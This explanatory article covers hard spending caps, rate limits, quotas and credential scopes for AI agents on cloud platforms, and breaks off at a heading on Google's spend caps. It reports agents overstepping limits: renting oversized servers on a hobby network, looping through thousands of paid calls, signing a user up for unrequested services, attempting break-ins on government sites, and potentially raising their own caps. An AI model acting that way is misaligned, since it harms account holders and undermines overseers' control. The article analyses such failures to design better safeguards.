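# Hard limits on spending, rate and permissions for AI agents in cloud, payment and API platforms

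## What a hard limit is and how an agent spends money

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, services and other programs. Agents rent servers, query databases, send email and buy things through accounts that people open for them with cloud providers, AI companies and payment firms. The account holder gives the agent a credential, which is a key, token or role that the platform accepts as proof that a request is allowed. What the agent can spend or change then depends partly on its own behaviour and partly on whether the platform can refuse its requests.

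A hard limit is a ceiling at which the platform refuses or stops further use without waiting for a person. Cloud providers have for years capped how many processors a customer may run at once, but two of the largest introduced hard spending limits only in 2026. Google Cloud launched one in July and Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in September, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026).

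### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a volunteer-run network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an account named JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site that hosts DN42's registry. The network engineer Lan Tian reproduced the text in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The sender said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and build an index of it. It said its deadline was the following week, when the AWS key its user had supplied would expire. It asked the administrators to do the registration work because its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. The administrators pointed it to the guide and closed the issue.

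Indexing the network meant port scanning, or probing addresses to see which services respond. Scans are fairly common on DN42, according to Lan Tian, and many members do not object to them. The agent's choice of equipment was unusual. It had full access to its operator's AWS account and chose five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, as InfoQ reported in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It added load balancers and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. DN42 members thought a rented server at $5 a month could have done the job.

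The operator stopped the agent after about a day, complaining about the cost and repeated card charges. About an hour later, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed repeated deployments of one CloudFormation template, a file that lists cloud resources for AWS to create together. Each deployment had created another copy of the servers and everything attached to them.

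This account relies on Lan Tian's write-up and on what the operator chose to disclose. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, looked for the underlying records and found that the registry issue requires a sign-in and that the public archive doesn't contain the email. Outsiders also don't know whether the operator had set up budget warnings. The incident is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do where no effective control exists, but it does little to show that any particular control failed.

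To start a server, an agent sends AWS a request (the call is named RunInstances) with its credential attached. AWS checks that the credential is genuine, that it permits the action and that the account has room for another machine. If so, AWS starts the machine and begins metering its use. Some time later, it adds up the usage and charges the card. AWS can refuse a request for several reasons when it arrives, but in May 2026 the size of the operator's bill was not normally one of them. Kelly explains that AWS throttles the number of requests and the amount of hardware, but nothing in that path has access to the month's cost so far.

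A rented server also keeps costing money after the agent has finished with it. Switching off the agent does not switch off the servers it started, so even if the operator reacts quickly, the bill may keep growing until somebody finds and deletes all of them.

Other services charge by the call, and an agent can spend money faster on them. A financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its ledger when a corrupted value made one of its tools fail. The agent kept retrying, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a total cost of about $50,000, or a little over $3 a call, according to a Google Cloud and Mandiant report that Churchill describes in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). In another case, thieves took access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and used them to run AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The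 agency's AWS bill was normally $10 or $15 a month, but InfoQ reported a charge of $14,000 in a single day. A runaway agent and a thief look much alike to the platform, since both present a valid credential and make requests that the credential permits.

### Alerts, caps, rates, quotas and scopes

Most of what customers have called spending limits are alerts, which send a message when spending crosses a threshold but let use continue. The University of Illinois's undated *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* describes a typical alert. Each new AWS account at the university starts with a monthly budget of $500, and its owner gets an email when spending reaches 80% of that ($400). The email doesn't stop spending, so if it arrives on a Saturday night, the account can pass $500 long before anybody reads it.

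A spend cap is a hard limit on the money spent over a period, usually a month. Willison wants one that works as "after $X/month, cut this thing off and return errors". Google Cloud's spend cap, generally available since November 2026, pauses new usage of a service within a project once the project has used up its monthly budget for that service. It leaves existing resources in place. Customers still pay for whatever they use before the pause takes effect, as InfoQ noted in *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). The AWS spend limit combines a cap with alerts. It sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the monthly figure and then pauses the project. Heaton, in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (2026), found in October that AWS was still releasing it to a limited number of customers.

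A rate limit restricts requests, or tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure use), per unit of time. ctf.gg's *smileyctf 2025 infrastructure postmortem* describes how the organisers of a hacking competition hit one when Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped sending their emails and returned an error about an hourly limit. They waited an hour, but Azure blocked their emails again. Raising the limit could take up to 72 hours, which was longer than they could wait. Disruption like this partly explains why providers hesitate to impose hard limits.

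A quota restricts how much of a resource an account may hold or use. AWS, for example, limits the number of virtual processors that an account may run on demand. Most customers don't think about this limit until a busy day, according to DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026). Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. A key with a narrow scope might let an agent start small servers but not large ones.

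These limits bound different quantities, as the DN42 servers show. The five servers had 48 processors each, so under a quota of 64 processors, AWS would have started one and refused the second, however many times the agent resubmitted its template. A scope that allowed only small servers would have blocked all five, but an agent stuck in a loop could still have started many small ones. A rate limit would have slowed the copying without ending it. Only a spend cap limits the total cost, which is what the operator cared about, but it is also the only one of these limits that has to wait for billing data.

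### Three tests of a limit

Whether a limit will hold against an agent depends on who enforces it, who can change it and what it leaves out.

A control passes the *refusal* test if the platform itself rejects requests that violate it. Quotas and scopes pass, because AWS checks them against each request before acting on it. Alerts fail, and so does an instruction to spend no more than $50, which the agent may misread, forget or reason its way around. The DN42 operator promised to restart with a restricted AWS key and a strict scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The key would pass this test, but the scanning limit would pass only if something other than the agent enforced it. Kelly found no sign that the operator ever put either in place.

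A limit that passes the refusal test can still give little protection if the agent can change it. The *self-change* test is whether the agent's own credentials can raise or remove the limit. AWS accepts requests for larger quotas through an ordinary call, RequestServiceQuotaIncrease, so an agent whose scope includes that call can request a higher quota itself. In November 2026, DevToCash published a design for an agent whose job is to make these requests, subject to human approval and a fixed maximum. The provider may not grant a request automatically. When the competition organisers switched from Azure to Amazon's email service and requested a higher limit, Amazon asked what they meant to send. But full access like the DN42 agent's usually covers the account's own settings too, and a cap that the agent can delete protects the owner only if the agent leaves it in place.

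A limit passes the *coverage* test if every route to spending or harm goes through it. This is the easiest of the three tests to fail without noticing. As of November 2026, Google's spend caps cover the Gemini API, the Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, but not plain virtual machines, which the DN42 agent rented. A gateway is a service that an agent's requests must pass through and that can count, price or refuse them. Kelly, whose employer sells one, acknowledges that it governs only the calls that reach it, so an agent that still holds its own AWS key can go straight to AWS. A limit can also miss routes that nobody thought to list. Smith's *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a fault on his machine. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for AWS services he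 had not requested.

### The claim that agents need hard limits

After incidents like these, several writers concluded that spending needs hard limits. Willison wants hard budget caps to be the default on nearly every service that charges by use, with a checkbox for customers who prefer to take the risk. Churchill blames the $50,000 bill on the lack of a ceiling that halts the agent. A stronger version of the argument is that nobody can contain an agent without hard limits, where containing it means keeping what it can spend, reach or change within bounds set by people, whatever it attempts.

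The claim that agents need hard limits has a strong reading and a weak one, and people switch between them. The strong reading is that hard limits are necessary because no amount of supervision, careful instruction or good training will keep an agent within bounds without them. One convincing counterexample would disprove this. The weak reading is that hard limits are helpful because they reduce losses by enough to justify the disruption they cause when a capped application runs out of budget and stops working. Willison acknowledges this disruption but expects that most customers would still rather see errors than a surprise bill of $10,000.

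Much of the strong reading depends on what counts as a hard limit. If limits on scope count, the claim is close to true by definition, because an agent that can do anything with an account is bounded only by its own restraint, which is not containment in the sense given above. If only spend caps count, the claim looks much weaker. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who publicised the $14,000 theft, argued that account-wide rules against expensive server types would have prevented the damage in such cases. InfoQ concluded that controls AWS had offered for years would have blocked the requests in both that incident and DN42. On that view, the DN42 operator needed a hard limit, but not necessarily a spend cap.

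Survey evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, before AWS had announced its spend limits, 21% of enterprises in a VentureBeat survey could not stop runaway agent spending in real time. This suggests that many of the others believed they could, whether or not their cloud provider offered a cap. Their belief is weak evidence that their controls would stop an agent caught in a fast loop overnight.

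Even a perfect spend cap can't prevent every harm, because some harmful actions cost little. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites in at least four more incidents that year, though nobody had told them to. In one case the task was simple data retrieval, according to Slashdot's summary, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Such an attempt need not cost much, so it has to be constrained by scope, meaning which systems the agent can reach and what its credentials let it do there.

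Reuters reported on a hacking spree in which AI agents breached more than 100 companies at roughly $50 a break-in, a figure cited in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (slabb, 2026). At that rate, a hundred break-ins cost about $5,000, less than the DN42 operator's original bill for scanning a hobby network. A monthly cap of $500 would be tight enough to annoy many legitimate users but would still allow ten break-ins.

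## Why rate limits act at once and spending limits act late

A platform can count a request the moment it arrives, so a rate limit can act at once. Working out what the request cost may take a day, and an agent can keep spending until the platform has some figure to check against the spend cap.

### The token bucket

Many platforms enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket. Its tokens are permits to make a request and have nothing to do with the units of text that AI companies also call tokens, so "permit" is the clearer word. The bucket holds up to *b* permits and gains *r* new ones every second. When a request arrives, the platform does the following:

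1. It multiplies the time since the last request by *r* and adds that many permits to the balance, discarding any above *b*.
2. If the balance is at least one, it takes out a permit and passes the request on.
3. If the balance is below one, it refuses the request, usually with error 429, the standard web code for too many requests.

With a bucket that holds ten permits and gains one a second, an agent that has sent nothing for a while can make ten requests at once and then one a second. If it sends 50 in the first second, the platform accepts ten or eleven and refuses the rest.

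In any period of *t* seconds, the platform accepts at most *b* + *rt* requests. Each accepted request uses one permit, and the bucket starts the period with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rt* more. The bucket above therefore allows at most 70 requests in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. A customer can rely on this bound without predicting what the agent will try.

The check also takes little computation. The platform stores two numbers for each customer, the balance of permits and the time of the last update, and does the arithmetic before starting any billable work. A limit on text tokens works much the same way, except that longer requests use more permits.

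In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a thread on Google's developer forum from around the end of 2025, a customer reported that someone had obtained a key created during a training session and used it to make over a billion requests in about a month. The Gemini API refused 99% of them with 429 errors. The customer was billed $6,909 for the rest, or about $0.0007 for each of some ten million successful calls. At that price, a billion successful calls would have cost almost $700,000. Many of the refused calls were probably retries, so the rate limit may have saved less than that. The limit held spending to about $230 a day, but spending continued for a month because a token bucket keeps refilling.

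### From a request to a bill

When an agent calls one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service, Bedrock first writes a usage record with the account, the model and the number of input and output tokens. Many machines write these records at the same time, so AWS has to collect them, remove duplicates and add up the ones that belong together, a step called aggregation.

AWS then multiplies each total by a price. A single model call needs at least two prices, because input and output tokens cost different amounts. The sample report in AWS's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* has separate lines for the text a user named Bob sent to Claude 4.6 Opus, which cost $0.198, and the text the model returned, which cost $0.990.

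The provider next applies discounts. A large company may commit to a certain level of spending in return for lower prices and share that commitment among dozens of accounts, so what one account owes for an hour depends partly on what the others used in that hour. Credits and free allowances cause similar complications. The usage appears in a cost report only after these adjustments, and a separate budget check later compares the report's total with the customer's threshold.

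These calculations are simple, and most of the delay probably comes from waiting for usage records. A record that arrives late from one data centre can change the total, the discount and the final charge, so it makes sense to wait until nearly all the records are in and process them in batches. The pipeline is mainly meant to produce a correct monthly invoice, and a day's delay does no harm to that.

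The delay in billing data makes it much harder to stop an agent in time. InfoQ points out that CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records a request to start a server or run a model within minutes, while the cost shows up in billing data a day later. It therefore recommends setting alerts on the requests themselves, which gives an earlier warning, though someone still has to act on it.

AWS customers can also attach an automatic action to a budget, such as a policy that blocks certain requests across the account. This is closer to a hard limit, but the action runs only after AWS refreshes the budget. A practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that a thief could spend for hours before the policy took effect, long enough to run up the $14,000 that the three-person agency lost.

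Billing estimates can be wrong as well as late. From the evening of 16 July 2026 until the morning of 18 July, AWS showed customers inflated estimates, some in the trillions of dollars. In a statement quoted by The Stack, AWS said customers might have received false budget alerts. AWS's alarms detected the error within eight minutes but did not stop the estimates or alert its engineers, who heard about it from customers more than four hours later. A hard cap based on those estimates could have shut down applications that had spent almost nothing.

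### The $30,000 Bedrock bill

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection uses machine learning to look for unusual spending and sends an alert when it finds some. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026), published by the technology news site The Register, reports that one customer who relied on the service ran up $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges in April 2026 while trying out Claude Opus.

A gap in coverage is a likelier explanation for a loss like this than slow billing data. Spread evenly over the month, the bill comes to about $1,000 a day, so an alert that arrived a day late would still have let the customer avoid most of it. AWS's documentation stated that anomaly detection did not monitor products sold through AWS Marketplace, including Claude models on Bedrock, whose charges appear on the customer's bill under Anthropic's name. A customer could therefore turn on anomaly detection and get no warning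 about spending on a model that AWS hosts.

In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended the service to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, with no setup required. This closed the gap in coverage that probably affected The Register's reader, but the documentation still describes two delays. Detection can take up to 24 hours after the usage, and AWS needs ten days of history for a newly adopted service before it can detect anomalies in it. Someone using Claude for the first time at $1,000 a day could therefore spend $10,000 before AWS could detect an anomaly.

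### Counting across many servers

A platform could enforce a cap without waiting for the invoice by keeping a running total at list prices and refusing requests once the total reached the cap. Since discounts only lower a bill, this total would err on the high side, and the platform would sometimes stop requests too early but not too late. This is difficult because a large service runs on many servers, and all of them have to share the total.

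Suppose a customer has $5 left, and two servers each receive a request that will cost $4. If both servers read the total before either one updates it, both accept, and the customer spends $8. Programmers call this a race. The usual fix is a lock, which makes each server finish reading and updating the total before the next one can start. The same race can occur inside a single program whose agents share a budget. Khan (2026) tested that case in *Token Budgets*. A counter without a lock exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and a counter with a lock exceeded it in none.

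A lock makes the total exact but slows requests down, because they have to queue for it. If the total is stored on another continent, each request also waits for a round trip, which can take a tenth of a second or more. If the machine holding the total fails, the platform has to either refuse every request or let every request through.

Letting each server keep its own count and report it once a minute is much faster. But if 100 servers each accept $1 of use a minute, the customer can pass the cap by about $100 before the reports come in. The platform could instead divide a $500 cap in advance, giving each server $5. The total then can't exceed $500, but a busy server will start refusing requests at $5 even if the other 99 have used none of their shares. A reasonable compromise is to allocate the budget in small amounts that shrink as the cap approaches, which adds messages mainly when accuracy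 matters most.

Rate limiters that run on many servers have the same problem, but their errors matter less. If a platform accepts 5% too many requests in one minute, the error soon disappears. A monthly spending total carries every error forward to the end of the month. It may also have to combine charges from dozens of services, each with its own way of measuring use.

### How far spending can run past a cap

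The enforcement delay is the time between when an agent reaches a limit and when the platform stops further use. The overshoot is the amount the agent spends beyond the cap because of this delay. If the agent spends at most *R* dollars an hour, it spends at most *R* × *D* dollars during a delay of *D* hours.

Two more amounts go on top. Some requests will already be running when the platform stops accepting new ones, and the customer still pays for them. A hundred open calls at $3 each add $300. There are also charges that continue after the stop, such as rent for servers and storage that the platform leaves in place. If a cap takes effect at six on a Friday evening and leaves ten servers running at $2 an hour each, they will have cost another $1,260 by nine on Monday morning. This gives the bound:

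overshoot ≤ (highest spending rate × enforcement delay) + requests in flight + continuing charges

In February 2026, a thief used a stolen Gemini key to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours on the account of a company that normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Techzine reported that the company was a three-developer startup in Mexico and that most of the charges were for Google's Gemini 3 Pro image and text models. The owner said the bill would bankrupt the business if Google insisted on payment.

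The thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour, roughly 7,000 times the company's normal rate. At that rate, the thief would have reached a $200 monthly cap in about seven minutes. If Google had then taken ten minutes to stop the key, the overshoot would have been about $286 and the whole theft would have cost less than $500. With a delay of 24 hours, the overshoot would have been about $41,000.

The bound does not depend on the size of the cap. Lowering the company's cap from $200 to $20 would have saved it $180 without reducing the $41,000. When the delay is long, a customer can't make up for it by setting a low cap.

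The same calculation for other cases shows how much the result depends on the speed of spending. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reported that thieves who resell companies' access to AI models have left victims with bills of over $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total. The estimates below exclude requests still in progress and continuing charges.

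| Case | Average spending rate | Overshoot with a 10-minute delay | Overshoot with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the three-person agency | $583 an hour | $97 | $14,000 |
| Stolen Gemini key | $1,715 an hour | $286 | $41,000 |
| Resold access at $100,000 a day | $4,170 an hour | $690 | $100,000 |
| Agent stuck on a ledger | $50,000 an hour | $8,300 | Nearly the whole $50,000 bill |

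A spending cap can't reduce the cost of a burst that ends before the cap takes effect. The ledger agent ran for less than an hour, so a cap with a 24-hour delay would have taken effect long after it finished.

### When the spending rate grows

These estimates assume that the agent spends at a constant rate. An agent that rents servers can add more while the first charges are still being processed, as the DN42 agent did each time it deployed its template.

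Suppose an agent is spending $10 an hour when it reaches its cap, and every hour it adds servers that cost another $10 an hour. If the cap takes effect 24 hours late, the agent overshoots it by about $3,120, compared with $240 at a constant rate. In general, if the spending rate rises by *g* dollars an hour every hour, the growth adds ½*gD*² dollars to the overshoot after a delay of *D* hours, so doubling the delay quadruples this part of the overshoot.

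Sub-agents, which are agents that the first agent starts to handle parts of its task, can make the growth even faster, and they may be able to start sub-agents of their own. If spending starts at $10 an hour and doubles every hour, the overshoot after six hours is about $900, compared with $60 at a constant rate. After 24 hours it would in theory exceed $240 million, though on any ordinary account quotas and rate limits would stop the growth before then. If the delay is only ten minutes, the doubling adds about ten cents to the overshoot.

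A careful customer should therefore calculate the overshoot from the highest spending rate that the account's other limits allow, which may be far above the agent's highest rate so far. If a quota allows 64 processors and each costs 5 cents an hour, the agent can spend at most $3.20 an hour on them, and a 24-hour delay costs at most $77. Without a quota or a rate limit, there is no useful value of *R* to put in the bound, and a delayed cap guarantees nothing.

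Theft can follow the same pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI model credentials. Once a thief starts selling access to a key, spending rises with the number of buyers. The $1,715 an hour on the Gemini key is an average over two days, so if the thief started slowly, the last hours cost much more.

### What a rate limit does to the bill

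A rate limit caps spending when each request has a maximum price. If no request costs more than *p* dollars, the customer spends at most *p* × (*b* + *rt*) in *t* seconds. The platform can enforce this cap without billing data.

The case of the agent stuck on a ledger is a good test of how much this helps. Every account of the incident goes back to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The company is unnamed and the figures are round, so calculations based on them are rough. Churchill adds that the corrupted value was a null (an empty entry) and that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. Its loop disrupted live transactions as well as costing money.

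The agent made its 15,000 calls at a rate of more than 250 a minute, at an average cost of about $3.33 each. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have allowed 3,600 calls an hour, which at that average would have cost about $12,000, a quarter of what the company paid. The highest price per call isn't public. If the most expensive call cost $10, the limit would guarantee only a maximum of $36,000 an hour.

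The limit would also have left the agent running. At $12,000 an hour, it would have reached the same $50,000 in a little over four hours, and $288,000 in a day if nobody had noticed. Churchill suggests that a rate cap could have stopped the agent at its two-hundredth call, but only if the agent halts when the platform refuses a request. This agent overspent by retrying after a failure, and a token bucket gives a retrying agent another permit a second later.

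Customers can make a rate limit more effective by choosing the bucket size and the refill rate separately. Normal work tends to come in bursts, while a runaway agent keeps making calls, so a large bucket that refills slowly restricts the runaway more than the work. With a bucket of 100 permits and 50 new ones an hour, the ledger agent could have made 150 calls in its first hour, for about $500. After that it would have spent about $167 an hour, for a total of roughly $4,300 over the first full day. Whether the agent could have done its normal job at that pace depends on how many calls the job needs, which a company can measure before choosing the settings.

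This method does not work for requests that start something with continuing charges, such as a server. These requests have no maximum price, so a quota is needed instead. A rate limit also applies only to the key or account it is set on. Mandiant describes attackers who pool many accounts on commercial AI platforms behind proxy servers, partly to get around billing constraints. An agent that holds several keys could similarly spread its calls among them, even if nobody intended it to.

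### Setting money aside before each call

A platform can avoid overshoot by setting money aside before each call instead of adding up the cost afterwards. Hotels do something similar when they place a hold on a guest's card at check-in. The procedure, called reservation, has four steps:

1. Work out the most that the call could cost.
2. If that is more than the remaining budget, refuse the call.
3. Otherwise, deduct the full amount and let the call run.
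4. When the call ends, put back whatever it did not use.

Suppose an agent has $1 left and each call could cost up to 40 cents. The platform holds 40 cents for each of two simultaneous calls, which leaves 20 cents, so it refuses a third. If the first call costs only 5 cents, the platform returns 35 cents to the budget and the third call can go ahead. The money spent plus the money on hold never exceeds the budget, however many calls run at the same time. This guarantee needs no billing data, but it requires a correct maximum cost for each call. The platform must also check the budget and deduct the hold in a single operation, or two servers could approve calls against the same money.

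The maximum cost of a call to an AI model is the price of the input plus the price of the longest output the caller allows. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 16,000 tokens could cost up to 50 cents. If the output is only 800 tokens long, the call costs 12 cents, and the platform has held about four times the actual cost.

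Gaps of this size are common because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. The default method that Khan tested reserved four to six times the actual cost. An agent with many open calls may then have new calls refused while most of its budget is unspent. Lowering the output limit shrinks the holds but cuts off answers that exceed it.

Reasoning models cause a more serious problem. They generate text to work through a question before answering, and providers charge for this text even when users can't see it. Khan found that the limit on output did not reliably cover these hidden tokens in OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's models with extended thinking or DeepSeek-R1. A call can therefore cost more than the supposed maximum, which breaks the guarantee. For these models, Khan treats reservation as a second layer of protection, behind the providers' own settings that limit reasoning.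 This exception is large because many people run their agents on reasoning models.

Customers who make the reservations themselves also depend on the provider to report what each call used. If an agent cancels an answer halfway through, the final usage report may never arrive, as Khan notes, and the customer's software can't tell how much of the reserved money to return. The provider counts every token as the model produces it, including the hidden ones, so it could stop the model when the reserved money ran out. Spending would then stay within the reserved amount, though the customer would sometimes pay for an incomplete answer.

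A rented server has no maximum cost, but a platform could reserve the rent an hour at a time and shut the server down when the budget no longer covered the next hour. That would keep spending within the cap, but if the server held a company's live database, the shutdown could easily cost the company more than the rent.

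## Spending caps at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Before 2026, customers who paid AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure by usage generally had to build their own spending caps, using the providers' alerts and a few ways to trigger an automatic response. All three companies have since introduced controls that block or stop usage, though each control covers only part of what an agent can spend.

### What customers had before 2026

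AWS's main tool was Budgets, which compares spending with an amount the customer sets. In September 2025, AWS let customers set budgets for custom periods, so that a three-month project could have a single budget, but they still received only an alert as spending neared the threshold (AWS, 2025).

AWS updates the data behind the alerts up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a December 2026 guide from the consultancy Convective. If the DN42 agent's bill built up evenly over a day, the agent was spending about $270 an hour and could have spent $2,200 to $3,300 between updates.

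AWS's budget actions can stop particular servers and databases as well as block new requests. Customers decide whether an action runs automatically or waits for approval. Convective runs actions automatically in accounts for experiments but requires approval in production, because shutting down a live application to control costs causes an outage.

Budget actions work less well for companies that split their work among many AWS accounts. An action in the central management account can impose a blocking policy on another account, but it can't stop that account's servers or databases. Such a policy could have prevented the DN42 agent from deploying the template again, but every existing server would have kept running.

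AWS also publishes an open-source tool, Budget Controls for AWS, that stops or deletes servers, databases and some other resources once spending crosses a threshold. It acts only on resources with a particular tag, so it does not affect a server that an agent starts without the tag. Storage and networking charges can also continue.

Customers who wanted to limit each person's use of AI models had to write code. *How to enforce per user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a page on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, includes a script that uses AWS's cost reports to add up each user's Bedrock spending since the start of the month. The script can't act on spending until it appears in those reports.

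Two Google executives, McMullin and Gupta (2026), acknowledged in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* that cost tools typically alerted managers without enforcing a cap. Many Google Cloud customers had therefore built their own controls that relied on destructive actions, such as disconnecting the means of payment. That stops a runaway agent but also cuts off unrelated paid services.

Azure budgets send emails and can also trigger an "action group", which starts automation the customer has set up. CIAOPS's *Stop Azure Billing Surprises* (2026) advises most users to leave the action group off and rely on the emails, with a separate alert for sudden spikes. Topedia's *Microsoft 365 Pay-as-you-go budget limits in the Microsoft 365 Admin Center* (2025) notes that with Microsoft's pay-as-you-go budgets for its Copilot assistants, the warning arrives 24 hours late and the service keeps running and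 charging.

Home-made caps often run in the same account as the agent. If the agent has full access there, they fail the self-change test.

### The AWS spend limit

AWS announced its spend limit on 16 September 2026, according to Willison. A customer on a paid plan can set a monthly limit on each of up to ten projects. The limit applies to charges before tax and excludes credits. When a project's usage reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources.

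AWS launched a hard spending limit in September but still restricts who can use it. Convective said on 4 December that AWS doesn't sell one at all, which overlooks the launch but is accurate in practice for anyone without access.

The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS bases the estimate on the month's spending so far and the resources now running, and if the previous month's activity was high, that becomes the minimum. Because AWS considers hitting a limit disruptive, it wants normal variation to trigger one only rarely.

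The minimum makes the limit a poor way to stop a runaway agent. The servers the agent has started raise the minimum, so the operator may not be able to set a limit of $50. In that case, AWS tells customers to stop the resources first. Even after the cleanup, an accident that cost $6,500 last month could keep this month's minimum near that amount.

The project owner can also switch on three optional controls that act before the limit:

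1. About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from launching. It applies a service control policy, which blocks requests across an account whatever its own credentials permit. Existing resources keep running, but an application that adds servers when traffic rises can no longer do so.
2. About five days before, AWS pauses idle resources. It treats an ordinary server as idle if, over the last 14 days, its processor use peaked below 5% and its network traffic stayed under 5 MB a day.
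3. About four days before, AWS pauses the most expensive active resources. It chooses from rented servers, databases, Lambda functions, Bedrock and SageMaker, its machine-learning service.

A project that spends a steady $10 a day under a $300 limit would reach the limit on the 30th of the month. AWS would stop new launches around the 23rd, pause idle resources around the 25th and pause the most expensive ones around the 26th. The owner would have a week to notice that something was wrong.

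A fast agent can use up the budget in much less than a week. If it starts spending $270 an hour when the project has $200 left, it will reach the limit in about 45 minutes. All three controls are then due at the same time, and they help only if AWS updates its forecast within those 45 minutes. Even then, pausing idle resources wouldn't help, because servers that the agent started that morning have no 14-day record of inactivity. AWS is rightly cautious about the last control, saying it "might" prevent the costs of a runaway function or a spike in Bedrock use.

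### What AWS deletes when it pauses a project

AWS uses "pause" for several operations, some of which the customer can't undo. When it pauses an expensive server under the early controls, it copies the attached disks to snapshots and then terminates the machine. The owner can launch a new server from the snapshots, which incur a small storage charge. But AWS also releases the old server's fixed public address, so anything that relied on that address needs changing.

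AWS stops databases without deleting their data, but it continues to charge for storage. A stopped database restarts automatically after seven days, and AWS stops it again if the project is still likely to exceed its limit. For a Lambda function, AWS disconnects the events that trigger it and doesn't change the code, so no data is lost.

The biggest loss is custom AI models. Some Bedrock customers reserve capacity for a model (provisioned throughput) and pay for it whether or not they use it. AWS can end that charge only by deleting the reservation. If the customer fine-tuned the model, AWS also deletes its weights, the numbers that training produced. The training data remains in storage, but the customer has to train the model again.

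These deletions happen only if the customer turns on the optional early control on expensive resources. When spending reaches the limit, AWS stops every resource in the project but preserves the data. The owner can reactivate the project by raising the limit, but may have to restart some resources by hand. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

Owners should assume that a paused project stays paused until they raise its limit. The documentation gives no other way to reactivate one, and a 90-day deletion period would make little sense if projects resumed by themselves. However, AWS's September announcement described the project as paused "for that month", which suggests that it resumes the next month.

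AWS does not publish how long it takes to enforce a spend limit after a project reaches it. It classes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets, and if they rely on the same data as ordinary budgets, a project could run for 8 to 12 hours past its limit. But AWS also describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month. If enforcement is delayed, AWS could guarantee that only by absorbing any charges above the limit.

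AWS seems to leave some usage off the bill while a project is paused. When the owner reactivates the project, the new limit must be at least the month's spending to date plus "any usage that was not charged". The customer may therefore have to pay for that usage after reactivating.

The spend limit passes the refusal test because AWS stops the project without waiting for a person. It does less well on self-change, because an agent with the project owner's access could raise or remove the limit. Anyone with access to the project can see the limit, but only the owner can manage it. The owner can raise it at any time with immediate effect, or remove it, after which AWS no longer monitors the project's costs. The customer therefore needs to give the agent a lesser role.

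The strongest point of AWS's design is that the final pause stops every resource in the project, so it would have stopped the DN42 agent's servers, load balancers and functions. Its weakness is that an agent that can work in a second project that has no limit can keep spending there.

### New limits on AI spending at AWS

On 1 December 2026 AWS introduced separate budgets for AI services, which can run by the day, week or month. A short period helps when an agent misbehaves overnight, because a $10 daily budget puts much less money at risk at any one time than a $300 monthly one. Control Cloud, a vendor of cloud-management software, reports in *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* that AWS now displays Bedrock spending within minutes of use.

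These budgets can block further use, but only of Bedrock and only for a whole account. Blocking starts within minutes after spending reaches the limit, and AWS bills for any use in the meantime. A budget for a single user or group can only send notifications. Spending on reserved capacity and on Guardrails, Bedrock's content filters, does not count towards the limit.

This is probably the best of AWS's controls for preventing an agent from changing its own limits. The customer sets the block from the management account, so an agent with credentials for an ordinary account shouldn't be able to lift it, even with full access to that account.

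AWS announced a finer control the same day. Amazon Bedrock Gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget, which AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in a speech is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model" (Goldstuck, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Companies can choose an alert or an automatic stop. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Ross Kelly, 2026) gives the example of a research team with a higher limit than the accounts department.

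The gateway was in gated preview at launch, so not all customers could use it (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Faisal adds that each response shows how much of the budget remains. A well-designed agent could use that figure to save money for the end of its task, but the limit applies even if it doesn't.

A gateway that checks the budget before each request passes the refusal test, though spending could still go somewhat over the cap if the total is out of date or requests arrive at the same time. Like any gateway, it misses calls that an agent makes directly to a model.

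### Google Cloud's spend caps

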